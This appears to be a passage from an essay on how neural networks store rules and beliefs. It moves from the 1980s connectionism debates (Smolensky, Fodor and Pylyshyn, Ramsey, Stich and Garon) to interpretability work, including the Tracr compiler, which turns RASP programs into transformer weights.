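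For larger networks, Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that rules are usually only approximate. In the models he had in mind, the units stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use, so it takes many units to represent what a symbolic program represents with one symbol. The weights play the role of the program, and each acts as a soft constraint that pushes the result one way but can be outweighed by the others. The network may appear to follow firm rules, but it will typically depart from them in some cases. Smolensky compared such rules to classical mechanics, which is a good approximation to quantum mechanics under many conditions.

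Towell and Shavlik's promoter network behaved much as this view predicts, since the extracted rules usually gave the same answers as the network but seldom reproduced its mistakes. The two-of-three perceptron, however, has an exact rule, so using weights does not in itself make rules approximate. Smolensky, who favoured networks, thought it far from clear that they had enough computational power for high-level reasoning, and he considered them hard to analyse.

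He also explained that science, law and organisations depend on written rules because many people can access them, different people can check whether someone has applied them correctly, and beginners can use them. MYCIN's tetracycline rule has all these advantages, even without the reason behind it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, accepted that networks can represent things but argued that thought needs structured symbols, in which complex representations contain simpler ones as parts. Their main evidence, which they call systematicity, is that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions. If each thought were a separate unit in a network, a person could have one without the other.

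A network might have a unit for "P and Q" with a strong connection to a unit for "P", so that the first switches on the second. This produces the right inference, but the connection does not make "P" a part of "P and Q", and the labels on the units are only there for the researcher. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could at most be the machinery on which a symbolic mind runs. If they are right, trying to understand thought from the weights is like trying to understand a spreadsheet from a computer's transistors.

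Touretzky thought that they went too far in applying this criticism to distributed representations. He had already worked with Hinton on a network that ran if-then rules, though people had designed it to do so. Touretzky explains that connectionists had an answer to the comparison with transistors. Engineers arrange a computer's circuits to carry out a fixed set of instructions, so describing the computation as instructions loses nothing. A learning procedure is only meant to reduce errors and doesn't require such a description to exist.

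Touretzky still expected that networks would need symbols for harder tasks. He objected that the networks of the time only classified or transformed patterns, so their success proved no more than the thermostat's. He thought they lacked, among other things, the variables that let a person know that whoever plays the waitress in a restaurant will bring the menu. That objection is weaker now, because even GPT-2 small can work out which of two names in a sentence should come next, and larger language models handle restaurant stories easily. Their success does not show whether they use structured symbols internally, so researchers have to examine each network to find out.

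### Looking for single beliefs

Rules and beliefs raise a similar question about storage. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, opens with a 1981 remark by David Rumelhart and Donald Norman that information is stored "everywhere" rather than in any particular place. In 1990, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if human memory worked this way, the consequence would be drastic.

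People normally treat beliefs as separate. Someone can forget one fact and keep the rest. A woman may have two reasons to go to her office but act on only one. Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 68 weights if each layer connects fully to the next. They trained a second network on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "fish have eggs".

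The second network had no extra part for the extra proposition, and its weights differed from the first network's throughout. In each network, the same weights contributed to the answers for all the propositions. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that no separable part of either network stored any one belief. They argued that if human memory is like this, then beliefs as people ordinarily understand them do not exist.

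The difference between the two sets of weights is weak evidence by itself, because networks trained on identical propositions can also end up with different weights. The point about shared weights is stronger, and a single perceptron illustrates it. In the first training run, the two-of-three perceptron never made a mistake on 110, the case where only the first two referees approve. It classifies 110 correctly because of corrections made on other cases, so none of its numbers is a record of 110.

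The main reply to Ramsey, Stich and Garon is that they should have examined the network's activity instead of its weights. When the network receives "dogs have fur", its hidden units take on a particular pattern of activity. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that such patterns may fall into groups that correspond to beliefs, even if the weights do not. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated this reply and argued that activity disappears when the network processes something else, whereas people keep their beliefs while thinking about other things or sleeping.

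A defender of beliefs can say that a belief is a disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to produce the right pattern when the question comes up. The network clearly has such tendencies. Ramsey, Stich and Garon objected that these tendencies are not separate causes, so one cannot produce an action while another stays idle. Whether this matters depends on whether ordinary talk of beliefs assumes that they are separate causes. A glass can be fragile without containing a separate part that makes it fragile, and perhaps people can have beliefs in the same way.

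Either reply might defend the existence of beliefs without making the weights any easier to read. An engineer who wanted the network to forget "dogs have fur" would still have no line to delete. But what is true of a network with 68 weights need not be true of every network. Bushnaq and colleagues changed a language model's behaviour by editing one emoticon part. That behaviour is much simpler than a belief, but it has a fairly separate place in the model's weights.

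### A program compiled into weights

If the difficulty came simply from using numbers, a written program would become unreadable as soon as someone converted it into weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, tested the conversion. Their compiler, Tracr, takes a program in a small language called RASP and produces the weights of a transformer that carries it out. One example calculates what share of the letters so far are "x":

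```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. The second selects all positions up to the current one, and the third averages the marks over those positions. For the text "xacx", the results are:

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
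| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The Tracr compiler first lists the program's steps and the values each can take. It implements steps that handle one position at a time as small layers of units, and uses attention for steps that combine positions. It then assigns each piece to a layer of the transformer. An intermediate language, Craft, labels every dimension of the network's internal signal, and the compiler finally converts the labelled pieces into ordinary weight matrices.

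The example's internal signal has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the letters, their positions and a constant 1, and the other two are *is_x* and *frac_prevs*. A reader who has the labels can follow the program through the weights. One layer of units reads the dimension for the letter "x" and writes to *is_x*, then an attention layer averages *is_x* and writes the result to *frac_prevs*. Lindner and colleagues note that training could, in principle, arrive at weights like these.

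Without the labels, the same reader sees only 14 numbered dimensions and several matrices. Someone could make the task harder by mixing the dimensions and adjusting every layer to undo the mixing when it reads them. The transformer would compute the same fractions, but hardly any weight would connect one named thing to another. The rule would still be in the weights, but the reader would need to know the mixing to find it.

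Lindner and colleagues trained one matrix to compress the model's signal into fewer dimensions, leaving all the other weights unchanged. The matrix compressed the signal whenever a layer wrote to the signal and expanded it whenever a layer read from it. With six dimensions instead of 14, the model did the task essentially as well as before. In a version with eight dimensions, *is_x* and *frac_prevs* mostly kept their own dimensions, the positions shared overlapping directions, and the letters "a", "b" and "c" disappeared because the task does not need them. The researchers could recognise all this because they knew the original program.

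Compression had a more surprising effect on a program that sorts numbers. The compiled version represents each number's correct position by switching on one of several dimensions. After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but it seemed to represent the position by the size of a single value. Its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The compiler's labels were therefore no longer an exact guide, even though training changed only one matrix and penalized departures from the original layers.

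*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) addresses the problem of turning compiled weights back into programs. Compiled weights are a favourable case because a researcher can check the recovered program against the original. A network that learned from examples has no original program to check against. Training also does not label the network's dimensions, so researchers have to work out the labels themselves and test them one by one.
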